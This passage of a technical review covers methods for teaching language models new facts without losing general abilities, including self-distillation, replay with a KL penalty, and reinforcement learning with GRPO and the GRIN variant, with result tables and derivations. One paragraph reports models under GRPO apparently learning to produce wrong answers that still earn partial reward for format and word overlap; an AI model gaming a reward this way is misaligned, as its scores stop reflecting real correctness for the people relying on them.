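Suppose the student gives the new answer probability p = 0.001 and the teacher gives it q = 0.95. The forward gradient is then −0.95. If the student and teacher split the remaining probability among the other cities in the same proportions, the reverse divergence is about 3.0 nats and the gradient is 0.001 × (−6.9 − 3.0), or about −0.01. The reverse gradient towards the new fact is almost a hundred times weaker because it weights each token by the student's current probability for it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the forward direction worked better in practice. Zhu and colleagues also used the forward direction for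 SDFT, so the weak reverse gradient cannot explain their poor results.

Their own method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, replaces the student's attempt with the reference answer. The teacher sees that answer in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's distribution at each token of it, so the training text always contains the fact. The three models then answered 38 to 46 percent of the news questions correctly, about as many as with ordinary fine-tuning. General ability also differed little from ordinary fine-tuning, ranging from 0.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. For one of the models, adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, to keep the model close to the original, did not help it learn more news, and a strong penalty made it learn much less.

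The amount of practice may explain part of the disagreement. In *MixSD*, on-policy self-distillation taught 99 percent of the smaller invented world in up to 20 passes, with eight attempts at each question. After one pass through SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B answered only 8.3 percent of the questions, about half as many as with standard fine-tuning. The teacher's prompt also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher the whole article, while Zhu and colleagues gave it only the reference answer in their comparison.

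Training on self-written answers can also work less well than training on another model's answers when a model is taught facts one after another. In another test, O'Neill and colleagues taught their sequence of 20 invented facts using 24 varied prompts per fact instead of one repeated statement, then asked the model about the first 19.

| Training on the varied prompts | Correct answers about earlier facts |
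|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers by Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% |
| Distillation along the teacher's answers | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |

On-policy training worked better than training on fixed answers from the teacher, but neither matched ordinary fine-tuning on text by Claude, a stronger model. This counts somewhat against the view that a model forgets less when the targets are in its own words. Claude's answers may have spelled out consequences that were absent from the smaller teacher's answers. The teacher was also the current model, including all earlier updates, so it could pass on damage from those updates.

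In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught one fact and then ten others, using either varied examples or one repeated statement at each stage. Accuracy on the first fact was about 38 points higher when they taught the later facts with varied examples rather than a repeated statement. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. Repeating one statement also changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, so smaller weight changes may explain part of the benefit of varied examples.

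## Technical questions and answers: loss of general behaviour and its repair by replay

A model can also generate its own answers to ordinary requests unrelated to the new facts. Fine-tuning on these answers alongside examples that teach the facts might protect the model's general abilities. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) tested this with real technical facts, after measuring what ordinary question-answer fine-tuning damages.

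### Facts from recent articles

The experiments used SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which have three to four billion parameters each. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning that earlier training had already turned them into assistants. One set of facts came from technical documents on energy and engineering, and the other from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models were released. One article, for example, reports that simvastatin reduced brain damage from a stroke more when delivered by nanoparticles than when given alone. Each set had 9,600 question-answer pairs covering 3,561 facts, and each model made one pass through one set.

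The test had 512 questions per set, which asked about the taught facts in new wording. Three other language models compared each answer with the source, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them found all its core facts supported. With C correct answers after training and C₀ before, acquisition is

A = 100 × (C − C₀) / 512

This is a net figure. When SmolLM3 learned the engineering facts with replay, it gained 59 correct answers but lost 30 of its original 50, though some of these changes may reflect inconsistent judging.

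Forgetting is the average fall on five general tests:

F = (1/5) Σₖ max(0, Gₖ⁰ − Gₖ)

where Gₖ⁰ and Gₖ are the scores on test k before and after training. A gain on one test cannot make up for a loss on another.

### Damage to written answers

The table shows the effect of standard fine-tuning, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject.

| Test | Task | Change in score | Median reply before | Median reply after |
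|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | −44.9 points | 190 words | 20 words |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | −28.0 points | 242 words | 42 words |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning problems | −36.0 points | 122 words | 54 words |
| HumanEval+ | Writing short programs | −30.5 points | 46 words | 23 words |
| MMLU | Choosing among four options | −0.4 points | – | – |

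Scores on the four tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. For MMLU, Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the four options, so the model did not have to write a reply and could not lose marks for one that was too short or badly laid out. MMLU's questions also differ from those in the other four tests, so this contrast does not isolate the effect of scoring. The medical fine-tuning experiment described earlier is better evidence of that effect, because scores on the same trivia questions fell sharply with written answers and barely at all with options.

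On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program failed to extract an answer from 45 percent of replies, up from 6 percent. Accuracy among the answers it could extract fell from 76 to 64 percent. Much of the loss therefore came from how the models presented their answers, but they also reasoned less accurately, perhaps because they wrote out less of their working.

The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general requests averaged about 340. Fine-tuning can shorten even replies that are already brief. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning reduced the average length of a three-billion-parameter Llama model's replies to trivia questions from 7.1 to 4.7 tokens. Shorter replies are harmless for trivia, but a mathematics problem often needs several lines of working.

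### How far length explains the failures

One IFEval prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging them to vote. SmolLM3 originally wrote a suitable letter of 155 words. After standard fine-tuning on the biomedical facts, it wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This failed the check because of the capital P. The same sentence in lowercase would have passed, even though it is too short to be much of a letter.

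The wider results are similar. After standard fine-tuning, the pass rate fell by only 11 percentage points for instructions about length, but it fell from 90 to 13 percent for required opening or closing phrases and from 90 to 35 percent for formats such as lists and sections.

Shi and colleagues compared 60 fine-tuned models and found that those with shorter replies, relative to the original model's, tended to lose more accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.84 on the three tests examined. But the training methods that shortened replies also changed the models in other ways. A fairer comparison uses only questions that the original model answered correctly, and only replies whose length is within about 25 percent of the original model's.

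| Test | Failures after standard fine-tuning | Failures after fine-tuning with replay |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 43% | 10% |
| MATH-500 | 41% | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 27% | 11% |

Few replies from the standard models were this long (only 17 on MATH-500), so the figures in the first column are rough. Still, the standard models failed far more often when their replies were about as long as before. Short replies are a useful warning sign of damage, but making a damaged model write more would probably not repair it.

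### The replay loss

Before fine-tuning, each model answered 9,600 general requests once, with up to 512 tokens per answer. The requests covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. During fine-tuning, every batch contained equal numbers of factual examples and saved answers. The loss was

L = L_facts + λ L_replay

L_replay = average over saved answers of (1/n) Σₜ KL(p₀(· | r, z₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | r, z₍<t₎))

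L_facts is the usual loss on the factual answers. In the second term, r is a general request and z is the saved answer, n tokens long. The frozen original model gives the probabilities p₀, and the model being trained gives p. The weight λ was 0.25.

The gradient of this KL divergence with respect to the logits is p − p₀. Suppose the original model gives the end-of-reply marker a probability of 0.01 after the first sentence of a letter, and training on short factual answers has raised this to 0.6. The gradient on that marker's logit is then 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59. After multiplication by λ, this pushes the logit down with a strength of about 0.15, which makes the model more likely to continue the letter.

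At the start of training p equals p₀, so the replay term exerts no push. For a small change δ in the weights, it is approximately

L_replay ≈ ½ δᵀ H δ

H = average over saved positions of Jᵀ (diag(p₀) − p₀p₀ᵀ) J

The matrix J describes how each logit at a saved position responds to each weight. If a weight change δ leaves all the logits at those positions unchanged, then Jδ = 0 and the penalty is zero, even if δ greatly changes the model's outputs elsewhere. The penalty therefore protects behaviour in other contexts only to the extent that that behaviour depends on the same weights in a similar way. Elastic weight consolidation uses the same mathematics but usually keeps only the diagonal of H, so it ignores how weights act together.

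### Which contexts to protect

Shi and colleagues kept λ the same and changed what the models replayed.

| Replayed text | What the model matches | Change in IFEval | Reply length compared with the original | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −44.9 points | 11% | 28.1 points |
| The factual answers themselves | Full distributions | −43.3 points | 19% | 20.6 points |
| The model's unprompted text | Full distributions | −14.2 points | 62% | 9.2 points |
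| Other writers' answers to general requests | Single tokens | −7.4 points | 74% | 7.5 points |
| The model's own answers to general requests | Single tokens | −4.0 points | 82% | 3.1 points |
| The model's own answers to general requests | Full distributions | −2.6 points | 85% | 2.4 points |

Acquisition hardly varied, at 14.0 to 15.7 points, so the models did not keep their abilities simply by learning fewer facts.

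The second row is a version of the frozen-copy penalty, which preserved older facts well in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. It did little for instruction following, as the formula predicts, since a question about a drug trial and a request for a letter are very different contexts. The comparison is not quite even, because the factual answers were short and gave the penalty only about a tenth as many positions to act on. Kaplan and colleagues also used a weight of 1 instead of 0.25.

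The comparison with unprompted text is more precise, because Shi and colleagues matched the number of replayed tokens. This kind of replay comes from Marek and colleagues, who gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a text. The model produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, a passage about Cinderella or some Python code. They used such samples while teaching the model Verilog, a hardware description language, and a KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting.

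However, they measured forgetting with MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, which may not reveal a loss of instruction following. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that replaying unprompted text preserves much of a model's behaviour as an assistant, but less than training the model to respond as an assistant does. Shi and colleagues used lower penalty weights than Marek and colleagues, so stronger replay of unprompted text might do better.

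### Whose answers to replay

The general requests came from a dataset that already had answers. When the models trained on the dataset's answers instead of their own, forgetting rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points. Both versions used the ordinary next-token loss, so the difference comes from the answers.

SmolLM3 did especially badly with the dataset's answers, losing 18 and 12 points on MMLU in the two subjects. About half of the academic answers in the dataset began with an empty reasoning section, and the model had begun to produce them too. But removing the empty sections and training again did not restore the MMLU scores, so the cause remains unknown. Replaying the model's own answers with full distributions balanced acquisition and forgetting clearly better than replaying the dataset's answers in only two of the six settings, after allowing for chance in the choice of test questions.

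Shi and colleagues did not try a KL penalty on the dataset's answers, which might have worked much better. In the Verilog experiment, Marek and colleagues replayed text from another model's pretraining data. Training on this text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay, but a KL penalty on the same text worked as well as one on the model's own samples. The source of the text may matter much less with the KL penalty because it only keeps the model's predictions on that text close to what they were before, while the next-token loss trains the model to write like the text.

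For the model's own answers, the choice of loss made little difference. If a token is sampled from p₀, the average gradient of the next-token loss equals the KL gradient, p − p₀, though individual samples are noisier. That noise alone can do damage. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that training Qwen3-32B only on its own answers still made it worse at following instructions, probably because any finite batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution, and the errors accumulate as training moves the model away from its starting point.

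The company also trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents, with similar results to those of Shi and colleagues.

| Training | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% the model's own chat answers | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

Chat answers from the same model protected its abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. In the last row, the original model was the teacher on general prompts. This almost completely restored instruction following and also raised the score on company questions, so some of the knowledge had probably been hard for the model to recall after the first stage. A trainer may therefore be able to repair a damaged model without teaching it the facts again.

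### Replay against other methods

Shi and colleagues compared replay with seven other ways of training on the same facts. The table shows six of the methods.

| Training | Acquisition | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 15.2 points | 28.1 points |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 5.1 points | 13.7 points |
| On-policy self-distillation | 8.5 points | 14.2 points |
| Training on the model's rewrites of the factual answers | 12.7 points | 11.5 points |
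| Weighting each token's loss by its probability | 2.9 points | 30.6 points |
| Replay of the model's own general answers | 15.5 points | 2.4 points |

The method that weights each token's loss tests the idea that learning unlikely tokens causes forgetting. It multiplies the loss on a token by the probability p the model currently gives it, which reduces the upward push from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For "Trieste", at a probability of 0.001, the push falls from 0.999 to about 0.001. If unlikely tokens were the main cause of the damage, this method should have done much less damage than standard fine-tuning, but it did slightly more, and it taught the models very few facts. The models were still practising short answers, which may be enough to change how they respond to everything else.

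LoRA halved the damage but cut learning of the new facts by two thirds, so it did more damage for each fact learned. SmolLM3 answered slightly fewer engineering questions correctly after LoRA than before. Other experiments also give little support to LoRA's reputation for protecting general abilities. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on mathematical text, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA reduced learning from the company documents and still damaged instruction following.

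Pletenev and colleagues fine-tuned with rank-1 LoRA and saw scores fall on MMLU and TruthfulQA. MMLU scores fell further when they added ten known facts or ten paraphrases for each new fact, though paraphrases helped preserve TruthfulQA scores. Short factual training can also damage multiple-choice performance, and adding known facts to the training data is a poor substitute for replaying varied requests.

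Replay roughly doubles the number of examples in each training step, and the saved answers contained about ten times as many tokens as the factual ones. Training on the biomedical facts took 1.6 to 2.2 GPU-hours per model, two to three times as long as training on rewritten answers. This is little compute for models of this size, and a trainer can reuse the saved answers for other subjects.

However, the models did not learn many facts. After training with replay, they answered 37 to 39 percent of the biomedical questions correctly, compared with 11 to 19 percent before. For engineering, they correctly answered only 21 to 24 percent of the questions that had a usable answer key. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts late, so one pass through the data is probably not enough. Longer training might do more damage, and nobody has shown that replay would still prevent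 it. Nobody has tested larger models either, or abilities that the replayed requests don't cover, such as refusing dangerous requests or using very long prompts.

Replay may also protect behaviour better than knowledge. MMLU scores fell by 1.3 points on average with replay, slightly more than with standard fine-tuning, and Shi and colleagues did not separately test facts that each model had known before fine-tuning.

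### Replaying text without the old facts

Unrelated text can help preserve facts too. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it could recall them all, then trained it on other facts. In some runs they mixed in strings of random words or general text from a knowledge-rich collection, with two extra examples per fact. None of this text contained the first set of facts. The table shows how many of those facts the model still recalled.

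| Text mixed in | Random codes | PopQA facts | TriviaQA facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| Random words in the first stage | 28.8% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| General text in the second stage | 27.8% | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| Both | 53.2% | 84.9% | 88.9% |
| Random words in the second stage | 2.1% | 31.2% | 22.3% |

For the random codes, replaying a tenth of the original pairs raised recall only to 41.6 percent, less than the best mixture of unrelated text did. The benefit of mixing in unrelated text depends on the model. Mistral 7B forgot far fewer of the TriviaQA facts without the mixture, and adding it slightly lowered recall.

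Chen and colleagues explain the effect through gradients. If A is the first set of facts and B the second, one small step of training on B changes the loss on A by about

ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_B · ∇L_A

To first order, the model forgets A when ∇L_A and ∇L_B point in opposing directions. Text mixed into the second stage adds its own gradient to ∇L_B and may make the step less harmful to A. But the model was trained on A until its loss was close to zero, where ∇L_A is also close to zero, so the first-order effect should be very small at first. The curvature of the loss, as in the formula with H, probably matters more.

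In these experiments, a KL penalty towards a reference model did not improve recall of the random codes. Averaged over three choices of second-stage facts, recall was 17.5 percent with the penalty and 17.8 percent without it. Using LoRA on randomly chosen parameters raised recall to 57.8 percent, although the two stages could train some of the same parameters. LoRA protected earlier facts in these experiments, but it did little to protect general abilities in the others.

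Adding general text did not help with every kind of second stage. After training on GSM8K's word problems, the model recalled only 9.4 percent of the TriviaQA facts, and adding general text lowered this to 2.8 percent. Perhaps it had learned to begin every answer with several lines of working, which would count as wrong on a test that requires an exact short answer. Shi and colleagues' models instead learned to give short answers and then failed at tasks that needed long ones.

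## Rewarding correct answers: what reinforcement learning does for factual recall

Nearly all the methods described so far put the right answer in front of the model, or in front of a copy that acts as its teacher. In reinforcement learning, the model answers from its weights alone and receives only a score. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model samples a group of N answers to each question. A program or another model gives answer i a reward Rᵢ, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage compares this reward with those of the rest of the group:

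Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s

where R̄ is the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model is asked eight times where Ilse Varnholt keeps the lighthouse, and it gives the correct answer, "Trieste", once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so "Trieste" gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven wrong answers gets −0.38.

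### When no attempt succeeds

If the model gives the right answer with probability p, a group contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 0.0001 and N = 8, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is about 0.08 percent. In the other 99.92 percent of groups, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. On average, it takes about 1,250 groups to get one with a correct answer.

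The average push on the right answer's logit is just as weak. The expected reward is p, and its derivative with respect to that logit is p(1 − p), again about 0.0001, whereas question-answer fine-tuning starts with a push of 0.9999. Dividing by s gives the rare successful groups more weight, but it doesn't help the groups without a success. Shi and colleagues' probability-weighted loss, which taught their models very few facts, applies the same push of p(1 − p) to each answer token.

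Reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model from a single success, at least when the model is learning a new habit. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on a puzzle in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually opens an obstacle. Occasionally the rule has changed, and the model should switch to another tool after two failures. Before reinforcement learning began, they calculated how many groups of attempts should contain a successful switch. About one run in ten learned to switch when 10 such groups were expected, half did with about 35, and nine in ten did with 80. Splitting the same number of attempts into fewer, larger groups made learning less likely, because a second success in a group adds little to the first.

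If the same count applied to a single fact with a probability of 0.0001, the model would need about 44,000 groups of eight, or 350,000 attempts, to have an even chance of learning it. This is only a rough illustration. A success on one obstacle in the puzzle also taught the model to switch on others, whereas learning where Ilse Varnholt works doesn't help it recall where anyone else works. But a single fact might need fewer successes than a general habit.

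### Practising on rare facts, testing on common ones

Reward can do more for facts that a model has stored but rarely gives as answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which the facts used for training could not explain any improvement on the test. They took 5,000 questions from PopQA and counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared close together in Dolma, a public collection of text. Presumably, facts with no such appearances were absent from pretraining, and the model had often seen those with more than 100.

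From both groups, they kept only questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong in three separate runs. The model then trained on 731 of the presumably unseen facts and was tested on 208 of the often-seen ones. The two sets shared no relations, so the model could not improve on the test just by learning, for example, which birthplaces are common answers.

| Training method | Source of the training answers | Test accuracy |
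|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The dataset | 1.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model's correct answers, sampled once | 2.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model's correct answers, resampled for every batch | 9.6% |
| GRPO | All the model's answers, sampled once | 3.4% |
| GRPO | All the model's answers, resampled on each pass | 7.7% |
| GRPO | All the model's answers, resampled for every update | 10.1% |

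A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached 7.1 percent accuracy with GRPO and 0.6 percent with supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's answers. Fresh samples evidently mattered much more than lowering the probability of wrong answers, since the best supervised version got 20 questions right and GRPO got 21.

The questions were selected less strictly than it sounds. Dolma is not Qwen's own training data, so the counts are only a guide to what the model had seen. Three wrong answers also don't show that the model can't recall a fact, because a model that gives the right answer a fifth of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time. The training depended on questions the model could sometimes answer, since no group would have earned a reward if the model could never have produced the right answer to any of the 731 questions. Some of the rewarded answers may have been lucky guesses.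 The experiment is good evidence that practice at answering improves access to other facts, but it does not show that reward can teach facts a model has never seen.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better navigation of stored knowledge. A reasoning model asked what the medical code 57.95 means may first recall the chapter, then the range 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure, replacing a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, scored 54.1 percent on multiple-choice questions about such codes when it answered directly and 71.7 percent when prompted to work through the hierarchy. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved only from 77.8 to 79.2 percent with the same instruction, presumably because it already searched this way.

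Copying another model's reasoning seems to be a poor substitute for practice. A Qwen model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 37.5 percent on direct questions about the codes, while a reasoning version of the same model scored 48.2 percent. In 80 percent of the 40 wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model used words such as "wait" but never really abandoned its first guess.

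### Better recall without written reasoning

Recall also improves when the model writes no reasoning, so better navigation through written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) told models to give a single short answer and trained them using GRPO with groups of five. A larger Qwen model judged whether each answer was correct. They also removed any test question that asked for a fact in the training data. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into a search engine.

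| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 55.9% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's answers | 26.2% | 57.3% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 29.7% | 59.5% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| GRPO | 39.1% | 65.2% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

GRPO beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning by a wide margin on Natural Questions, but by little more than a point on PopQA. It did not help on SimpleQA, where the models had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

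In this experiment, unlike the previous one, training on the model's own correct answers did much worse than GRPO. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues sampled new answers only once per pass and kept one correct answer per question, while Zhang and colleagues resampled for every batch.

Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO training moved probability towards answers the models could already give. They sampled up to 256 answers to each question before and after training. One or two attempts after training succeeded about as often as 16 or 32 attempts before it, but with 256 attempts the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. If GRPO had mainly added new facts, the gap should have remained.

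They also looked at Natural Questions items that the models had answered wrongly before training when always choosing the most probable token. Training corrected about 52 percent of these errors when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 random samples, and still corrected 6 to 13 percent when it had never appeared.

Questions of this last kind were also the most useful to train on. They made up about 18 percent of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83 percent of the improvement from training on the full set. An equally large set of questions that the model usually got right produced 31 percent. This is compatible with the sampling problem because a right answer can be missing from 128 samples without being extremely rare. An answer with a probability of 0.5 percent will be missing about half the time, but the model would have an 18 percent chance of giving it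 at least once over eight passes with five attempts each. Across many such questions, that is enough for training to begin, and training on those answers can make other right answers more likely. For an answer with a probability of 0.01 percent, the chance over the same 40 attempts is only 0.4 percent.

Part of the measured improvement may come from clearer answers. People checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 and 59 of them, a rise of 14, while the people accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8. The judge never accepted an answer that the people rejected, but it rejected 11 correct answers before training and 5 after. The samples are small, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

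### Putting the right answer into the group

If the model never produces the right answer, the trainer can add it to the group. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, do this in a method called GRIN (Golden-GRPO Injection), which has three stages:

1. The model turns each sentence of the new documents into questions and answers, and trains on them with ordinary question-answer fine-tuning.
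2. With a whole document in its prompt, the model writes more varied questions and a reference answer to each, much as in Self-QA.
3. The model makes eight attempts at each of these questions without the document, and the trainer adds the reference answer as a ninth member of the group.

The advantage in the third stage is Rᵢ − R̄, without the division by s. With rewards of 0 and 1, if all eight attempts fail, the mean reward including the reference answer is 1/9. The reference answer then gets an advantage of 0.89, and each failed attempt gets −0.11. If four attempts succeed, the reference answer's advantage falls to 0.44, and if all eight succeed, it is zero. The trainer multiplies the ordinary next-token gradient on the reference answer by this advantage. Training therefore starts close to question-answer fine-tuning, and the reference answer has less influence as the model begins to succeed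 by itself.

Earlier methods for mixing in answers from other models multiply the update by the ratio of the trained model's probability for the answer to the probability given by the model that wrote it. If these are 0.001 and 0.95 for "Trieste", the ratio is about 0.001, so the update almost disappears when a large one would be most useful. GRIN leaves this ratio out.

Hou and colleagues tested GRIN on Qwen3-4B with two sets of documents. BLANK contains 776 articles on subjects the model could not answer questions about. COUNTER contains 252 articles with names, dates and numbers changed to contradict what the model had already learned. Some questions asked for one fact, some for several facts from different places, and some required an inference, such as working out a person's age from two dates.

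| Training | BLANK, one fact | BLANK, several facts | BLANK, inference | COUNTER, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Self-Tuning, an earlier supervised method | 54.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 24.6% |
| GRIN with supervised fine-tuning in stage 3 | 27.6% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| GRIN with ordinary GRPO in stage 3 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| GRIN with LUFFY, which uses the probability ratio | 35.2% | 9.6% | 16.4% | 29.6% |
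| GRIN | 52.5% | 21.2% | 31.7% | 43.7% |
| No training, document in the prompt | 76.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 57.5% |

On BLANK, GRIN did no better than Self-Tuning on single facts, but it answered over four times as many inference questions, which require using the facts. On COUNTER, it led on single facts too, scoring 54.6 percent to Self-Tuning's 35.1 percent. Before training, at least one of five sampled answers gave the original fact for 90 percent of COUNTER's single-fact questions. After GRIN, this fell to 24 percent.

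Ordinary GRPO did worse than the sampling problem alone would explain. If the model never sampled a correct answer, it should have kept what it learned in the first stage, but on BLANK it scored below the untrained model. This is possibly because the reward also gave points for the right format and for sharing words with the reference answer. Answers in a group could then earn different rewards even when all of them were wrong, and the model could learn to write wrong answers that earned more of these points.

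GRIN's lead was much smaller on Llama 3.2 3B, where it averaged 30.5 percent on COUNTER and Self-Tuning averaged 27.2 percent. Hou and colleagues did not measure damage to other abilities, but they penalised drift from the original model at least 50 times as strongly as is usual in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because learning the new facts changed the weights so much early in training.

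### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

The evidence on forgetting comes mainly from models that learned skills rather than facts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They ran GRPO and supervised fine-tuning with many settings to compare models that had learned a new task equally well. GRPO left scores on six other benchmarks almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only with larger losses on those benchmarks.

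To find out what determines forgetting, they used a small network that first learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, and counted any even digit as a correct answer to a picture of an even one. Forgetting meant getting worse at clothing. They compared it with

KL(original model ‖ trained model)

averaged over examples of the new task. A curve based on this one number explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight changes explained 34 to 58 percent, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71 percent.

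Since several answers were correct, they could work out which targets would move the network least. Let p be the original model's probabilities, C the set of correct answers, and P_C their total probability. For any target distribution q that includes only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_C) − log P_C

where p_C is p restricted to C and scaled up to sum to 1. The last term is fixed, so the best target is p_C. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the model gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "2" and "8" 0.1 each, and the odd digits 0.5 in total. The ideal target is 0.6 for "4" and 0.2 each for "2" and "8", at a divergence of 0.69 nats. A teacher who labels every even digit "2" forces a divergence of 2.3 nats, although this label is just as correct.

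Sampling from the model and keeping only the correct answers produces exactly p_C, which is why reinforcement learning tends to end up near the original model. But when Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training to teach the small network the ideal targets directly, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from the distribution the model learns, and supervised training with the right targets can provide it too. They tested the ideal targets only on the digits, since nobody can list every correct answer to an ordinary request.

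Chen and colleagues, in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with GRPO. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, where the answers used for supervised training came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In Countdown, the model must write an equation that reaches a target number. The loss is the average drop on the other tasks, so a negative figure means a slight improvement.

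| New task | Supervised, gain on new task | Supervised, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain on new task | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 points | 27.8 points | 18.4 points | 3.4 points |
| MMLU | 11.1 points | 38.5 points | 14.6 points | −0.2 points |
| Countdown | 25.5 points | 36.4 points | 60.4 points | −0.5 points |

The researchers then removed parts of GRPO to see which one mattered. Dropping its KL penalty usually made little difference. REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare answers within a group, learned less but in most cases caused about as little forgetting. The remaining difference from supervised training was that the model learned from its own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. Most of this forgetting disappeared when the model wrote new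 answers at the start of each pass, which took much less compute than sampling for every update.

Weak updates do not explain the difference in forgetting. Shi and colleagues' probability-weighted loss makes equally weak updates while training on answers from a dataset, and it did not reduce forgetting.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. For example, a small Qwen model lost 14 points after supervised training on MMLU with a divergence of 3.0, but less than one point after GRPO on Countdown with a divergence of 34.9. Comparing different tasks this way may be unfair, because divergence adds up over more tokens when answers are longer. But even within MMLU, a small Llama model lost more when trained on its own earlier answers than on the larger model's, although training on its own answers produced a lower divergence.

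Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, show how a teacher's wording could cause forgetting by itself. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may favour one of them. In a simple linear classifier, supervised training on that teacher's answers changes the scores of the different wordings. These changes can give a wrong answer the highest score on another task. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct wording equally, so a model that starts with no preference among them never develops one, and in the theory it forgets nothing.

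The proof assumes exact averages rather than averages over a handful of sampled answers, and real language models always start with preferences about wording. For the same question, reinforcement learning moves the part of the classifier that separates right from wrong in the same direction as supervised training does, but multiplies the step by the model's current probability of being right. That probability is close to zero for a new fact, so the step is much smaller than in supervised training.

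### From skills to new facts

The part of this that most plausibly applies to new facts is about wording. There are many ways to say that Ilse Varnholt works in Trieste, and a model will probably change less if it learns the fact from a sentence it might have written itself. On-policy self-distillation uses this idea while giving the teacher the fact that the student lacks.

The fact itself leaves no such choice. If "Trieste" is the only correct answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, then P_C is 0.001, and becoming completely certain of it requires a divergence of at least 6.9 nats. Reinforcement learning cannot find a closer solution. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that even a model trained with reinforcement learning began to forget when the new target lay far from where the model started.

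KL divergence on the new task may also predict forgetting poorly when the task is to learn facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places, the model learned every fact whether the names were random identifiers or resembled real cities, so its predictions on the new questions probably changed by similar amounts in both cases. But only the city-like names caused heavy forgetting.
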